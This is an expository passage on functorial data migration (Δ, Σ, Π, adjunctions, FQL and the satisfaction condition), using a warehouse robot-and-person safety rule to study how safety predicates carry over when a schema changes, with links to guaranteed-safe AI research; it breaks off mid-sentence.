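# Carrying Predicates Between Schemas with Functorial Data Migration

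## What does it mean to carry a predicate from one schema to another?

Functorial data migration is a method for moving data between databases whose tables have different layouts. It comes from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. The method treats a database's layout, its *schema*, and the rows that fill it, an *instance*, as separate mathematical objects. A map from one schema to another then determines how the rows can move. Wisnesky, Spivak and colleagues (2015), in *Functorial Data Migration*, trace this way of modelling data to Rosebrugh and others in the late 1990s. Spivak (2010), in *Functorial Data Migration*, added three standard migrations, written Δ, Σ and Π.

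The practical appeal of functorial data migration is reliability. Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, repeat a common belief that over half of database migration projects fail. They point out that with categories, one can prove in advance that the migrated data will fit the new schema and satisfy its constraints. But people also use a schema to express judgements about which states of the data are acceptable, such as safety rules. Because a rule like this is written in terms of the existing tables, it may no longer refer to anything once the tables change.

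A *predicate* is a condition that is either true or false. Carrying a predicate from one schema to another means finding a condition on the new tables that serves the same purpose as the old one. It is not obvious that a method for moving rows can also carry predicates.

### Schemas and instances

Take a warehouse floor with robots and people on it. The schema has four tables, Robot, Person, Cell and Zone, and three arrows:

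- at: Robot → Cell
- at: Person → Cell
- in: Cell → Zone

An arrow is a column whose entries point to rows of another table (database engineers call it a foreign key). The two arrows named "at" are different columns, and the table each one starts from tells them apart. Here are the data:

| Robot | at |
|---|---|
| r1 | c1 |
| r2 | c3 |

| Person | at |
|---|---|
| p1 | c2 |

| Cell | in |
|---|---|
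| c1 | z1 |
| c2 | z1 |
| c3 | z2 |
| c4 | z2 |

| Zone |
|---|
| z1 |
| z2 |

Arrows joined head to tail form a *path*. The path "at, then in" leads from Robot to Zone and takes r1 to c1, then to z1.

A *category* consists of objects, arrows between objects, an identity arrow on each object, and a rule that composes any arrow A → B with any arrow B → C to give an arrow A → C. Composing an arrow with an identity leaves it unchanged, and a longer composite is the same however it is bracketed. The warehouse schema becomes a category if we count every path as an arrow, including the path of length zero at each table. Its nine arrows are the four identities, the three columns, and the two-step paths from Robot to Zone and from Person to Zone.

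The schema can also contain *path equations*, each of which declares that two paths with the same start and the same end always give the same result. The warehouse has none. Suppose the manager adds a column assigned: Robot → Zone and wants every robot to stay in its assigned zone. The equation "at, then in = assigned" expresses this requirement. If r1 is assigned to z1 and r2 to z2, the data above satisfy the equation, but they would violate it if r1 drove to c3. Spivak argues that such equations belong in the schema, whereas in practice engineers often leave the application to enforce them.

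A *functor* is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves identities and composites. Sets and the functions between them form a category, and an instance is a functor from the schema to that category. The warehouse instance sends Cell to the set {c1, c2, c3, c4} and the arrow "in" to the function that takes c1 and c2 to z1, and c3 and c4 to z2. Since functors preserve composites, data that break a path equation are not an instance. Fong and Spivak describe an instance as the state of a database at one moment, so if the database models a warehouse, an instance is one state of the warehouse.

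### Maps between instances and maps between schemas

A *homomorphism* is a map between two instances of the same schema. It sends rows in each table to rows in the same table and respects every arrow, meaning that following a column and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then following the column. Category theorists call this a natural transformation. For example, if a second person p2 walks in at c4, the map that sends each old row to itself is a homomorphism from the old state to the new one.

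When robot r1 moves from c1 to c2, the map that keeps every name fails the test, because r1 now points to c2 while the map still sends c1 to c1. According to Spivak, any update amounts to one backward step, such as a deletion, followed by one forward step, such as an insertion. Here the database deletes r1 and then inserts it again at c2.

A *schema mapping* is a functor between two schemas. It sends tables to tables and columns to paths, and it preserves every path equation. In Fong and Spivak's example, an airline has two databases, one with separate tables for economy and first-class seats and another with a single table of airline seats. The mapping sends both of the separate tables to the single one. Every schema mapping gives Δ, which moves instances against the direction of the mapping, and Σ and Π, which move them along it.

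### The safety rule is not part of the schema

The warehouse's one safety rule is that no robot shares a cell with a person. The data above satisfy it, since the robots are at c1 and c3 and the person is at c2.

Could the manager write this rule into the schema, as with the assigned zones? No, and the reason is short. Suppose somebody proposes a list of path equations that expresses the rule, perhaps with the help of extra tables and columns. Consider the instance with exactly one row in every table. Each column has only one possible entry, so any two paths with the same start and end agree, and every equation on the list holds. Yet the only robot and the only person stand in the only cell. The equations admit a state that the rule forbids, so they do not express the rule. (The argument assumes that a table may hold any set of rows. Fixed data types such as the integers would need separate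 treatment.)

This fits Spivak's (2012) observation in *Database queries and constraints via lifting problems* that plain categories can express foreign keys and path equations but no other constraints. The paper adds *lifting constraints*, which require that wherever one arrangement of rows occurs, a larger arrangement containing it also occurs. For example, a lifting constraint can require every point of a network to have a line leaving it. Lifting constraints can express many useful rules, but not the warehouse rule, which needs a way to state an absence. The one-row-per-table instance satisfies every lifting constraint, because its single rows can fill any arrangement.

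Earlier researchers started from a richer notion of schema. Most used *sketches*, which are categories with additional requirements, for instance that one table contain all pairs of rows from two others. According to Spivak, only one of the three migrations is still available with sketches. There is therefore a tradeoff between how much a schema can express and how freely data can move along a mapping, and it affects a safety rule. Functors guarantee that migrated data satisfy the path equations, but that guarantee alone does not extend to the rule about the robots and the person.

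### Conditions on states and conditions on rows

"Predicate" can mean two things here, and it matters which.

The warehouse rule is a condition on a *whole instance*. It classifies an entire state of the floor as safe or unsafe. Such a condition is a *constraint* if a schema requires it to hold.

A condition on *single rows*, by contrast, is true or false for each row of a table. Fong and Spivak define a predicate on a set as a function from that set to the values true and false, or equivalently as the subset on which the function is true. On the table Cell, "holds a robot" is the subset {c1, c3} and "holds a person" is the subset {c2}. The word "and" corresponds to intersection, so "holds a robot and a person" is the empty set. If r1 drives to c2, "holds a robot" becomes {c2, c3} and the intersection becomes {c2}.

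The two senses connect through the *pattern*, a finite arrangement of linked rows that an instance may contain. In the warehouse, the hazard pattern is a robot row and a person row that both point to the same cell row. A query for this pattern returns every way of matching it to actual rows, and the safety rule holds exactly when the query returns no matches. In the original data, neither candidate pair (r1 with p1, or r2 with p1) fits the pattern, so the rule holds.

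The two senses pose different problems when the schema changes. Carrying a row condition requires deciding which new rows inherit the label, and if the table Cell disappears, there may be no suitable rows left to label. Carrying a whole-instance condition requires deciding which new states correspond to which old ones. The row condition also gives more information when something goes wrong, because it identifies c2 as the problem, while the whole-instance condition shows only that there is a problem somewhere. A method that preserves whether there is a problem may well lose which row it is in.

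### Splits, merges and two tests

A *split* replaces one table or variable by several finer ones. The warehouse might, for example, replace Robot by two tables, Arm and Cart. A *merge* replaces several tables, variables or values by one coarser one. The warehouse might stop recording cells and keep only zones, in which case c1 and c2 collapse into the single value z1. (Spivak also uses "splitting" and "merging" for rows, where one row becomes two or two become one within a fixed schema. That is a change of state, not a change of schema.)

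The natural schema mapping can run from the old schema to the new one or from the new one to the old. When the airline merges its two seat tables, the mapping runs from old to new. When the warehouse splits Robot, the mapping runs from new to old and sends both Arm and Cart to Robot. The mapping also runs from new to old when the warehouse drops its cells, even though this change is a merge. There, the new column from Robot to Zone maps to the old two-step path "at, then in". Knowing whether a change is a split or a merge is therefore not enough to tell which of the three migrations turns old states into new ones.

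What would count as success? Write φ for the old rule and φ′ for the new one, each true of the states it calls safe, and write s ~ t when the old state s and the new state t describe the same situation. There are two tests one could apply:

- *Exactness*: whenever s ~ t, φ′(t) is true if and only if φ(s) is true.
- *Soundness*: whenever s ~ t and φ′(t) is true, φ(s) is true.

An exact translation keeps the old rule's meaning. A sound translation may raise false alarms, but it never marks a state safe that the old rule would have marked unsafe. This asymmetry is deliberate because a needless stop delays the warehouse, while a missed collision may seriously harm p1.

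Exactness is better than soundness, but sometimes no rule is exact. Suppose the warehouse now records only zones, and the database places r1 and p1 in z1. Four old arrangements fit, since each could be at c1 or c2, and in two of the four they share a cell. An exact rule would have to classify the same new state as both safe and unsafe. A sound rule must classify it as unsafe, so it gives a false alarm on the original data, in which r1 and p1 were in neighbouring cells.

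Soundness alone, however, is too weak a test, because a rule that calls every state unsafe passes it and is useless. We also want to know how few false alarms a sound translation can raise. Both tests also assume the correspondence s ~ t. Someone has to supply it, and if they get it wrong, a translation can pass either test and still be dangerous.

### Who needs this

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes equipping such systems with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. People write the specification in the vocabulary of the world model,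 so the model has to be detailed enough to express it. The paper also notes that a more abstract set of states may make some specifications easier to express, or verification more tractable, but may reduce accuracy. Researchers therefore have reasons to change the variables of a world model, either to add detail or to make it more abstract.

The difficulty is visible in their formal definition, which fixes one set of world states. A world model takes a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of an AI policy and a world model over those states. If we replace the states, for example cells with zones, the old specification is undefined on the new model. Someone must write a new specification, and the definition does not relate it to the old one.

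The closest concept in the paper is what Dalrymple and colleagues call a sound abstraction, a coarser model whose dynamics allow for everything the detailed dynamics can do. This condition covers how states evolve but doesn't settle what happens to a rule about those states. They also discuss "conservative" safety predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The soundness test has the same asymmetry, but it compares an old formal rule with its replacement, while Dalrymple and colleagues compare a formal rule with what people mean by safety.

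The other obvious potential user is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with £59 million in funding, according to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). Version control, the tracking of successive and parallel edits, has been on its agenda from early on. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) judged that existing formats for digital twins (computer models of particular physical systems) could not adequately express or version-control probabilistic models. Participants in the programme discussion raised version-controlled knowledge representation as a topic, but no breakout session took it up.

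In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann bets on categorical foundations and asks for modelling languages whose structure supports version control. AI agents should be able to branch a formal model, backtrack and merge. Merge conflicts should "identify the violated constraint" instead of just showing which lines of text differ. "Merge" here means reconciling two branches of edits, though one of those edits may be a merge of tables.

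Ammann does not explain how to preserve a specification when the variables change, and the thesis does not list this as an open question. The closest passage is about transferring proofs between organisations with their assurance claims intact, which depends mainly on whether the recipient can trust that a proof belongs to the system in question. So neither the guaranteed-safe AI paper nor the ARIA thesis contains a method for the warehouse's problem.

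Yet the conflict reports that Ammann wants seem to presuppose one. Suppose one agent replaces cells with zones in its branch of the warehouse model, while another keeps the cells and adds a robot r3 at c4. When the two branches are merged, the software should report whether the result violates the safety rule. But the rule mentions cells, and the merged model may no longer have any. The software can't name the violated constraint until someone or something has determined what that constraint now is.

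## How do Δ, Σ and Π move data between schemas?

A safety rule classifies states, so translating the rule requires knowing how the states translate. A schema mapping F: S → T gives three ways to translate them. Δ turns instances of T into instances of S. Σ and Π turn instances of S into instances of T, usually with different results.

Spivak circulated *Functorial Data Migration* in 2010 and published it in *Information and Computation* in 2012. The constructions are older. Σ and Π are the left and right *Kan extensions*, which Daniel Kan introduced in 1958 along with the more general idea of an adjoint functor. Rosebrugh and collaborators brought both into database theory before Spivak's paper, but according to Spivak and Wisnesky's *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (2015), they did not identify Δ as the operation that connects the two.

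### Δ: composition with F

Let J be an instance of T, which means a functor from T to sets. Applying F first and J second gives a functor from S to sets, and this functor is ΔJ:

ΔJ = J ∘ F

Δ fills each table s of S with a copy of the rows that J has in table F(s), and fills each column by following the path that F assigns to it. The manager who drops the cells from the warehouse can use Δ, because that mapping runs from the new schema to the old one. For each robot, Δ follows the old path "at, then in" and enters z1 for r1 and z2 for r2. Person p1 gets z1 in the same way.

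According to Spivak, Δ can rename, delete and duplicate tables and columns. It never makes up or merges rows, since every row of ΔJ is a copy of a row of J.

### The formulas for Σ and Π

Moving data along F is harder because several tables of S may map to the same table of T, and F may miss some tables of T. To fill a table t of T, we have to look at how the arrows of T connect t to the tables that F reaches. Σ uses the arrows into t, and Π uses the arrows out of t.

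For Σ, list every pair (s, g) in which s is a table of S and g: F(s) → t is an arrow of T. These pairs are the objects of a *comma category*, written (F ↓ t). An arrow in it from (s, g) to (s′, g′) is an arrow m: s → s′ of S for which "F(m), then g′" equals g. Each pair contributes the set I(s) of old rows, and the formula is

(ΣI)(t) = colim I(s), over all (s, g) in (F ↓ t)

The *colimit* ("colim") combines all these sets, keeping their elements separate except that each element is glued to its image under every arrow m. A row of the new table is therefore an old row x from some table s, paired with an arrow g from F(s) to t, and some of these pairs count as the same row. *Algebraic Databases* (Schultz, Spivak and colleagues, 2016) compares the formula to multiplying a vector by a matrix, with each I(s) multiplied by the set of arrows from F(s) to t and the results added up over all s. Unlike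 ordinary addition, this sum also includes the gluing.

For Π, the arrows point the other way. The pairs (s, g) now have g: t → F(s), and they form the comma category (t ↓ F), in which an arrow from (s, g) to (s′, g′) is an arrow m: s → s′ for which "g, then F(m)" equals g′. The formula is

(ΠI)(t) = lim I(s), over all (s, g) in (t ↓ F)

The *limit* ("lim") is the set of consistent selections. A selection consists of one old row for each pair (s, g), and it is consistent if every arrow m takes the row selected at its start to the row selected at its end. Each row of ΠI is therefore a consistent tuple of old rows.

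The formulas also determine the columns. Under Σ, a column h: t → t′ takes the row (x, g) to the row (x, "g, then h"). Under Π, the column takes a selection for t to the selection for t′ whose entry at each arrow g′ out of t′ is the original selection's entry at "h, then g′".

Σ and Π can both create rows that the old data do not support. Suppose the new schema keeps everything in the warehouse and adds a table Battery with a column battery: Robot → Battery. The only pair for Σ is (Robot, battery), so Σ creates one battery per robot, which we might call "the battery of r1" and "the battery of r2". Π has no pairs, because no arrow leads from Battery to an old table. The only possible selection is therefore the empty one, so Π creates a single battery that both robots share.

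Spivak calls the rows that Σ creates *Skolem variables*. They are placeholders that someone can later equate with real values or with each other. Spivak's textbook *Category theory for scientists (Old version)* (2013) gives a recipe for the simplest case, where the old data consist of one row: enter the row, create a new row wherever a column would otherwise be blank, and repeat. The recipe may never stop if the schema has a column leading from a table back to itself.

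### One mapping, a coarse result and a fine one

The manager now replaces Cell and Zone with a single table called Place. The new schema T has the tables Robot, Person and Place, and the columns at: Robot → Place and at: Person → Place. The mapping F sends Robot and Person to themselves and both Cell and Zone to Place. It must send the column "in" to the identity on Place, because that is the only path from Place to Place.

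To compute Σ at Place, we need all arrows of T into Place. They give four pairs: (Robot, at), (Person, at), (Cell, identity) and (Zone, identity). Side by side, the corresponding sets have 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 9 elements. Now glue. The column "in" glues c1 and c2 to z1, and c3 and c4 to z2. The "at" columns glue r1 to c1, p1 to c2 and r2 to c3. Two clumps remain:

- z1, c1, c2, r1, p1
- z2, c3, c4, r2

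Each clump contains exactly one zone, so we can name the two places z1 and z2. The only arrows of T into Robot and Person are the identities, so Σ leaves their rows unchanged.

The only arrow out of Place is the identity, so Π at Place uses the pairs (Cell, identity) and (Zone, identity), connected by the column "in". There are 4 × 2 = 8 ways to pick a cell and a zone, and four of them are consistent, namely (c1, z1), (c2, z1), (c3, z2) and (c4, z2). Since the cell determines the zone, these correspond to the four cells. At Robot, a selection consists of a robot, a cell and a zone. Of the 16 candidates, only (r1, c1, z1) and (r2, c3, z2) are consistent, so there are still two robots.

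| New table | Rows under Σ | Rows under Π |
|---|---|---|
| Place | z1, z2 | c1, c2, c3, c4 |
| Robot | r1 at z1, r2 at z2 | r1 at c1, r2 at c3 |
| Person | p1 at z1 | p1 at c2 |

So the same mapping F and the same data give a coarse floor plan under Σ and a fine one under Π. F does not determine which plan matches what the manager meant by "place". The choice affects the safety rule because r1 and p1 share a place in the coarse plan but not in the fine one.

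Δ gives an easy way to check the table. The coarse plan is what Δ produced above when the manager dropped the cells. The fine plan is what Δ would produce if the manager dropped the zones instead and kept robots and people at their cells. Σ and Π reduce to Δ along another mapping here because every clump has a natural representative (its zone) and a single row (the cell) fixes every selection, but they do not always do so.

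### Adjunctions: why these two and not some others?

One could invent many other rules for filling the table Place. Σ and Π stand out because of how they relate to Δ. For every instance I of S and every instance J of T,

- homomorphisms ΣI → J correspond one to one to homomorphisms I → ΔJ
- homomorphisms ΔJ → I correspond one to one to homomorphisms J → ΠI

The correspondences must also be *natural*, meaning compatible with composing further homomorphisms at either end. Such a correspondence is an *adjunction*. Σ is the left adjoint of Δ and Π is its right adjoint, written Σ ⊣ Δ ⊣ Π. The same structure appears in logic, where Δ acts as substitution, Σ as "there exists" and Π as "for all". Spivak and Wisnesky quote the logicians' slogan, "quantification is adjoint to substitution".

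Counting the homomorphisms from ΣI to J illustrates the correspondence. Let J have two places, x and y, with one robot at each and one person at x. A homomorphism must send the person p1 to the only person in J, so it sends z1 to x and r1 to the robot at x. It can send z2 to either x or y, and must then send r2 to the robot there, so there are two homomorphisms.

There are also two homomorphisms from I to ΔJ. In ΔJ, both Cell and Zone contain the rows x and y, and "in" takes each row to itself. Again p1 goes to the only person, so c2 goes to x, and z1 and c1 must then go to x too. The zone z2 can go to x or y, and that choice determines where c3, c4 and r2 go. Every homomorphism from I to ΔJ therefore sends c1 and c2 to the same row, so none could have kept the distinction that Σ removed by gluing them together.

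For Π, let J have places x and y, with a robot at x and a person at y. A homomorphism from J to ΠI sends the robot to r1 or r2 and the person to p1. These images determine the images of x and y, so there are two homomorphisms. There are also two from ΔJ to I, because the options for the robot and person are the same and each cell's image determines the image of its zone.

The adjunctions also give ways to compare old data with migrated data. Take J = ΣI in the correspondence for Σ. The identity homomorphism ΣI → ΣI then corresponds to some homomorphism

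I → ΔΣI

called the *unit*. Taking J = ΠI in the correspondence for Π gives, in the same way, the *counit*

ΔΠI → I

Every homomorphism I → ΔJ is the unit I → ΔΣI followed by Δ of exactly one homomorphism ΣI → J. In this sense, ΣI is the best approximation to I among the instances J of T that have a homomorphism I → ΔJ. ΠI is the best approximation among those that have a homomorphism ΔJ → I. These properties define the two Kan extensions and determine ΣI and ΠI up to isomorphism, that is, up to renaming rows.

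Each adjunction has a unit and a counit, so there are also homomorphisms ΣΔJ → J and J → ΠΔJ. *Algebraic Data Integration* (2015) starts from the units and counits and derives the correspondence from two equations. For Σ and Δ, Σ of the unit followed by the counit must be the identity on ΣI, and the unit at ΔJ followed by Δ of the counit must be the identity on ΔJ.

All three migrations act on homomorphisms as well as on instances. For example, when a second person p2 enters at c4, the homomorphism from the old state to the new one gives a homomorphism between the two coarse floor plans and another between the two fine ones.

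### A round trip need not return the original data

The unit is a map from I to ΔΣI, which we get by migrating I along F with Σ and then back with Δ. In the warehouse, ΔΣI has two robots, one person, two zones and two cells, because Δ copies the two places into both Cell and Zone. The unit sends c1 and c2 to z1, and c3 and c4 to z2, so we can't recover from ΔΣI which of the two original cells in its zone r1 was standing in.

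Applying Π to I and then Δ gives an instance with 11 rows, more than the 9 in I, whereas applying Σ and then Δ gives 7. Δ copies the four places in ΠI into both tables, so ΔΠI has four cells and four zones. The counit leaves the cells unchanged and sends two zones to z1 and the other two to z2.

This happens because Δ turns any instance of T into a warehouse in which every zone has exactly one cell. The real warehouse doesn't meet that condition, so Σ merges cells and Π splits zones to make it fit. An instance J that starts on the new schema needs no such change, and in this example ΣΔJ and ΠΔJ are both isomorphic to J.

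According to Spivak, the round trips lose nothing in either direction only if F is an *equivalence* of categories, which roughly means that S and T are two descriptions of the same schema. Spivak's example splits a table of employees in two, with social security numbers in one half and salaries in the other. The split loses information if nothing links the halves, but loses none if each half has a column that points to the matching row of the other and the schema declares these columns to be mutually inverse.

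Spivak's condition is slightly too strict. Suppose robots work in teams and a column leader: Robot → Robot gives each robot's team leader, with the equation that leaders lead themselves. The manager adds a table Leader, a column that takes each robot to its leader's row in Leader, and a column that takes each leader back to its row in Robot, with the obvious equations. The enlarged schema and the old one are not equivalent as categories, but the new table adds no information because it can only contain the robots that lead themselves, and every round trip returns the original data. The exact condition is that F becomes an equivalence once we add all tables of this derivable kind to both schemas.

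Most changes that a manager would call a split or a merge meet neither condition, so lossless transport requires more than a schema mapping. *Foundations of Algebraic Architecture Theory* (2026) contrasts its own transport with general data migration and adds an exactness condition under which moving forward and pulling back undo each other.

### Projection, union and join

Database engineers usually know Δ as *projection* (keeping some columns of a table), Σ as *union* (pooling the rows of several tables) and Π as *join* (pairing rows that agree on shared columns). Fong and Spivak suggest the mnemonics "duplicate" or "destroy" for Δ, "sum" for Σ and "product" for Π.

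In one of Spivak's examples, the comparison is nearly literal. One table lists three people with first name, last name and social security number, and another lists four people with first name, last name and salary. F sends both to a single table with all four columns.

- Δ starts from the single table and projects it onto each of the two smaller sets of columns.
- Π returns the two people, Sue Smith and Alice Jones, whose names occur in both lists, each with a number and a salary.
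- Σ returns all 3 + 4 = 7 rows, with placeholders for the salaries missing from one list and the numbers missing from the other.

Under Σ, Alice Jones appears twice, once with a number and a placeholder salary and once with a salary and a placeholder number. Σ merges rows only where an arrow of the old schema connects them. No arrow connects the two lists, so her two rows stay separate even though the names match.

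The comparison with unions and joins becomes less literal when the target schema T has only one table and no columns. There is only one mapping from any schema to T, and Σ and Π along it each reduce a whole database to a single list. Fong and Spivak give an example with six emails, each with a sender and a recipient. Σ computes the connected components, which are two groups of people linked by chains of emails. Π answers a query for emails that people sent to themselves, and returns the one that Bob sent to himself.

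For the warehouse, that query finds the matches for the hazard pattern. A consistent selection from the entire schema is a robot, a person, a cell and a zone such that the robot and the person are both at the cell and the cell is in the zone. With the original data, none of the 2 × 1 × 4 × 2 = 16 candidates is consistent, so Π returns an empty list. If r1 drives to c2, Π returns one row, (r1, p1, c2, z1). The safety rule holds exactly when this Π is empty. Π alone is enough here because the hazard pattern uses every table of the schema exactly once, but one can also write other patterns as queries with Δ and Π.

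*Directed Homotopy, Sectional Invariants, and Functorial Databases* (2026) studies databases with no selection of this kind, meaning no coherent choice of rows across the whole schema. It measures how far a database is from having one by the smallest number of pieces that cover the schema and each allow a coherent choice. For the safe warehouse, two pieces suffice, one with the robots, cells and zones and another with the people, cells and zones.

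### How much can one compute with the three migrations?

Spivak and Wisnesky made the comparison with ordinary database operations precise. They defined a query language, FQL (Functorial Query Language), in which every query is a Δ followed by a Π and then a Σ, any of which may be trivial. They compared FQL with the standard algebra of four operations on tables: *select* (keep the rows in which two given columns agree), *project*, *product* (pair every row of one table with every row of another) and *union*.

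Their results cover translation in both directions. Every FQL query translates into the four operations plus *key generation*, which attaches a fresh identifier to each row. Key generation is necessary because Σ and Π produce rows whose identifiers do not occur in the original data. A computer can therefore run any fixed FQL query in time polynomial in the size of the data. They also used the translation to compile FQL into SQL, the usual database language.

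Conversely, FQL can express every query built from the four operations if tables may contain duplicate rows. Projection is a Δ, product is a Π, union is a Σ, and selection is a Π followed by a Δ. If tables must not contain duplicates, FQL needs one more operation, which merges rows that have the same value for every attribute. For example, if a table has the rows (x, y) and (x, z), using Δ to keep only the first column returns x twice, because Δ copies rows without comparing them.

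The translation out of FQL holds under three restrictions, two of which are needed because Π could otherwise return an infinite instance from a finite one. First, every schema must have finitely many arrows, counting paths. If a table with two rows, Alice and Bob, maps to a schema with one table and a column that leads back to it, Π returns a row for every infinite sequence of Alices and Bobs. Π must also match typed attributes, such as integers, one to one, because a new integer attribute would make it create a row for every integer.

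The restriction on Σ matters most for schema changes. Σ may only run along a *discrete op-fibration*, a mapping F such that for every table s of S and every arrow of T that starts at F(s), exactly one arrow of S starts at s and maps to it. Tables that F sends to the same table must therefore have matching columns. The mapping that combines an airline's economy and first-class seats has this property, because both tables list a price and a position. Σ is then a disjoint union.

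The mapping from Cell and Zone to Place lacks this property because two arrows from Cell, the identity and the column "in", both map to the identity on Place. The theorem therefore does not cover Σ along this mapping. The manager can still compute the coarse floor plan in FQL, but only by taking the shortcut of dropping the cells with Δ.

An unrestricted Σ can glue rows together along chains of any length and create placeholders. Spivak and Wisnesky state that select, project, product and union with key generation cannot implement it. For example, deciding whether two people belong to the same email group may require following a chain of emails of any length, but a fixed combination of these operations can follow only a fixed number of steps. Merging variables often requires this kind of gluing, so a merge is likely to need the part of Σ that the theorem leaves out.

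### Several migrations in a row

A schema with a version history has several mappings, say F: S → T and then G: T → U. Δ gives the same result whether we pull an instance K on U back along G and then F, or directly along the composite G ∘ F, because (K ∘ G) ∘ F = K ∘ (G ∘ F).

For Σ, the two-step and one-step results agree up to isomorphism, and the proof takes only a few lines. By the adjunctions, each of the following sets corresponds one to one to the next:

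1. homomorphisms from the two-step result to K
2. homomorphisms from the intermediate T-instance to the pullback of K along G
3. homomorphisms from I to the pullback of K along G and then F
4. homomorphisms from the one-step result to K

Since this holds for every K, and the homomorphisms out of an instance determine it up to isomorphism, the two results are isomorphic. The argument for Π is the same with the homomorphisms reversed. However, isomorphic instances may name their rows differently, so anyone looking up the "place z1" mentioned in a log entry needs the isomorphism first.

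Sequences that mix these functors are harder to simplify. One can always replace a Σ followed by a Δ with a Δ followed by a Σ, using a comma category as a new intermediate schema. The same works for a Π followed by a Δ. A Σ followed by a Π is the difficult case, but Spivak and Wisnesky prove that one can exchange these too under the op-fibration restriction, so any two FQL queries in a row are equivalent to a single FQL query.

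Without the restriction, their recipe fails. In one of their examples, a table has a column that points back to the same table, and the recipe returns the set of all rows instead of the set of connected components. For another example, they report that no finite replacement appears to exist. Spivak had earlier claimed that any sequence of migrations reduces to three steps, but withdrew the claim in a footnote to a later version of the same paper. If a schema has been split and merged many times, there may be no single query that takes the oldest data to the newest version, in which case the migrations have to run one after another.

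## Which statements stay true when data are migrated?

The warehouse's safety rule holds in the original data and in the fine floor plan that Π produces, but it fails in the coarse plan that Σ produces. We can predict this without computing either plan, because for each of the three migrations there are theorems about which statements carry over between the old data and the new, and in which direction. These theorems concern conditions on whole instances, so stating them requires a precise language for such conditions.

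### Translating a sentence along a mapping

The language is *many-sorted* first-order logic, which means that each variable stands for a row of one particular table and different variables can range over different tables. If r is a robot, r.at is its cell and r.at.in is the zone of that cell. The basic statements are equations between rows of the same table, such as r.at = p.at. "And", "or", "not", "for every row" and "there is a row" turn these into longer statements. A *sentence* is a statement in which "for every" or "there is" introduces every variable, so it is true or false of the instance as a whole.

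A pattern is a sentence that uses only "there is", "and" and equations. Two patterns matter here:

- *cell-sharing*: there is a robot r and a person p with r.at = p.at
- *zone-sharing*: there is a robot r and a person p with r.at.in = p.at.in

The original data contain zone-sharing, because r1 and p1 are both in z1, but not cell-sharing. The safety rule is "not cell-sharing".

Given a schema mapping F: S → T, we translate any sentence φ about S into a sentence F(φ) about T by replacing each table with its image and each column with the path F assigns to it. The mapping that merges Cell and Zone into Place sends the column "in" to the identity, so r.at.in becomes r.at. Both patterns therefore have the same translation, *place-sharing*: there is a robot r and a person p with r.at = p.at, where r.at is now a place. Because the two patterns have different truth values, the truth value of *place-sharing*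 can't match both, whichever migration we use.

### Δ and the satisfaction condition

For Δ, the theorem is as strong as one could hope. For every instance J of T and every first-order sentence φ about S,

ΔJ satisfies φ if and only if J satisfies F(φ)

For patterns, this follows from a proposition in Spivak's paper on lifting problems, which represents a pattern as a small schema R with a mapping into S. For cell-sharing, R has three tables (robot, person and cell) and two columns that point to the cell. A match consists of one row for each table of R, linked as the columns require. Composing the mapping R → S with F gives the translated pattern.

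ΔJ fills the table Cell with the rows that J has in Place, so a match in ΔJ is a choice from the same rows, subject to the same equations, as a match of the translated pattern in J. The two sets of matches therefore correspond one to one, which is more than the theorem needs. The proposition also covers patterns with some rows fixed in advance, such as a search for people who share a cell with r1. Spivak had schema evolution in mind. Users often see only the results of certain queries instead of the whole database, so it helps to know how a schema change will affect those results.

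The extension to all first-order sentences is an induction on how the sentence is built:

1. Following a path from a row of ΔJ gives the same result as following the translated path in J, because ΔJ = J ∘ F.
2. An equation between two such results therefore has the same truth value on both sides.
3. The truth of a sentence built with "and", "or" or "not" depends only on the truth of its parts.
4. "Every row of s" in ΔJ and "every row of F(s)" in J range over the same set, and so do the corresponding "there is" statements.

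For example, the sentence "every zone has exactly one cell" translates to "for every place z there is exactly one place c with c = z", which is true in every instance of T. Every ΔJ must therefore satisfy the original sentence, as the results of both round trips did.

If we treat J and ΔJ as descriptions of the same situation, F(φ) translates φ exactly. But the real warehouse, with two cells per zone, is not ΔJ for any J, so this correspondence does not apply to it.

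Direction is also a problem, because Δ moves data from T to S while sentences are translated from S to T. When the manager drops the cells, the mapping runs from the new schema to the old one, so the theorem translates new rules into old terms. For example, the new rule "no robot shares a zone with a person" holds exactly when the old data contain no zone-sharing. The manager needs a new version of the old rule about cells, which the theorem doesn't supply.

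Computer scientists know the theorem as an instance of the *satisfaction condition*. In *Institutions*, Goguen and Burstall (1992) responded to a "population explosion" of logical systems in computing, where each theorem prover tended to have its own logic. They defined an *institution* to capture what these systems have in common. An institution consists of signatures (vocabularies), the sentences and models of each signature, and a relation specifying which models satisfy which sentences. A map between signatures translates sentences forward and models backward. The main requirement, the satisfaction condition, is that satisfaction be "consistent under change of notation".

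*Generic partiality for 3/2-institutions* (2017) describes the many-sorted case. It gives each symbol of the smaller vocabulary the interpretation that its image has in the larger model, as Δ does, and translates sentences by renaming symbols. A schema mapping is slightly more general because it can send a column to a path of several columns, which the induction above already allows. *Logics of First-Order Constraints* (2021) builds an institution of first-order constraints over general categories and obtains the satisfaction condition "for free" from the way its definitions compose.

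Suppose that some assumptions about S logically imply a safety rule φ. The satisfaction condition ensures that their translations imply F(φ). If J satisfies the translated assumptions, ΔJ satisfies the original ones, so ΔJ satisfies φ and J satisfies F(φ). The manager can therefore keep an old safety argument after the schema changes, provided that the translated assumptions hold in the new data.

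According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, proof-oriented logicians have long criticised institutions for putting models first. Rocha (2026), in *da Costa and Tarski meet Goguen and Carnap*, relates ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain) without using models. Rocha requires only that a translation preserve consequence, meaning that whatever follows from a set of sentences must still follow after translation. The argument in the previous paragraph shows that translation along a schema mapping meets this requirement. However, a translated sentence can follow even when the original does not. For example, "Every zone has a cell" does not follow from the warehouse schema, but its translation is true of every instance of T.

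### Σ: patterns survive, absences may not

Σ and Π do not preserve all first-order sentences, but they do preserve some information about patterns. The reason is that a homomorphism takes matches to matches. If h is a homomorphism and r.at = p.at, then

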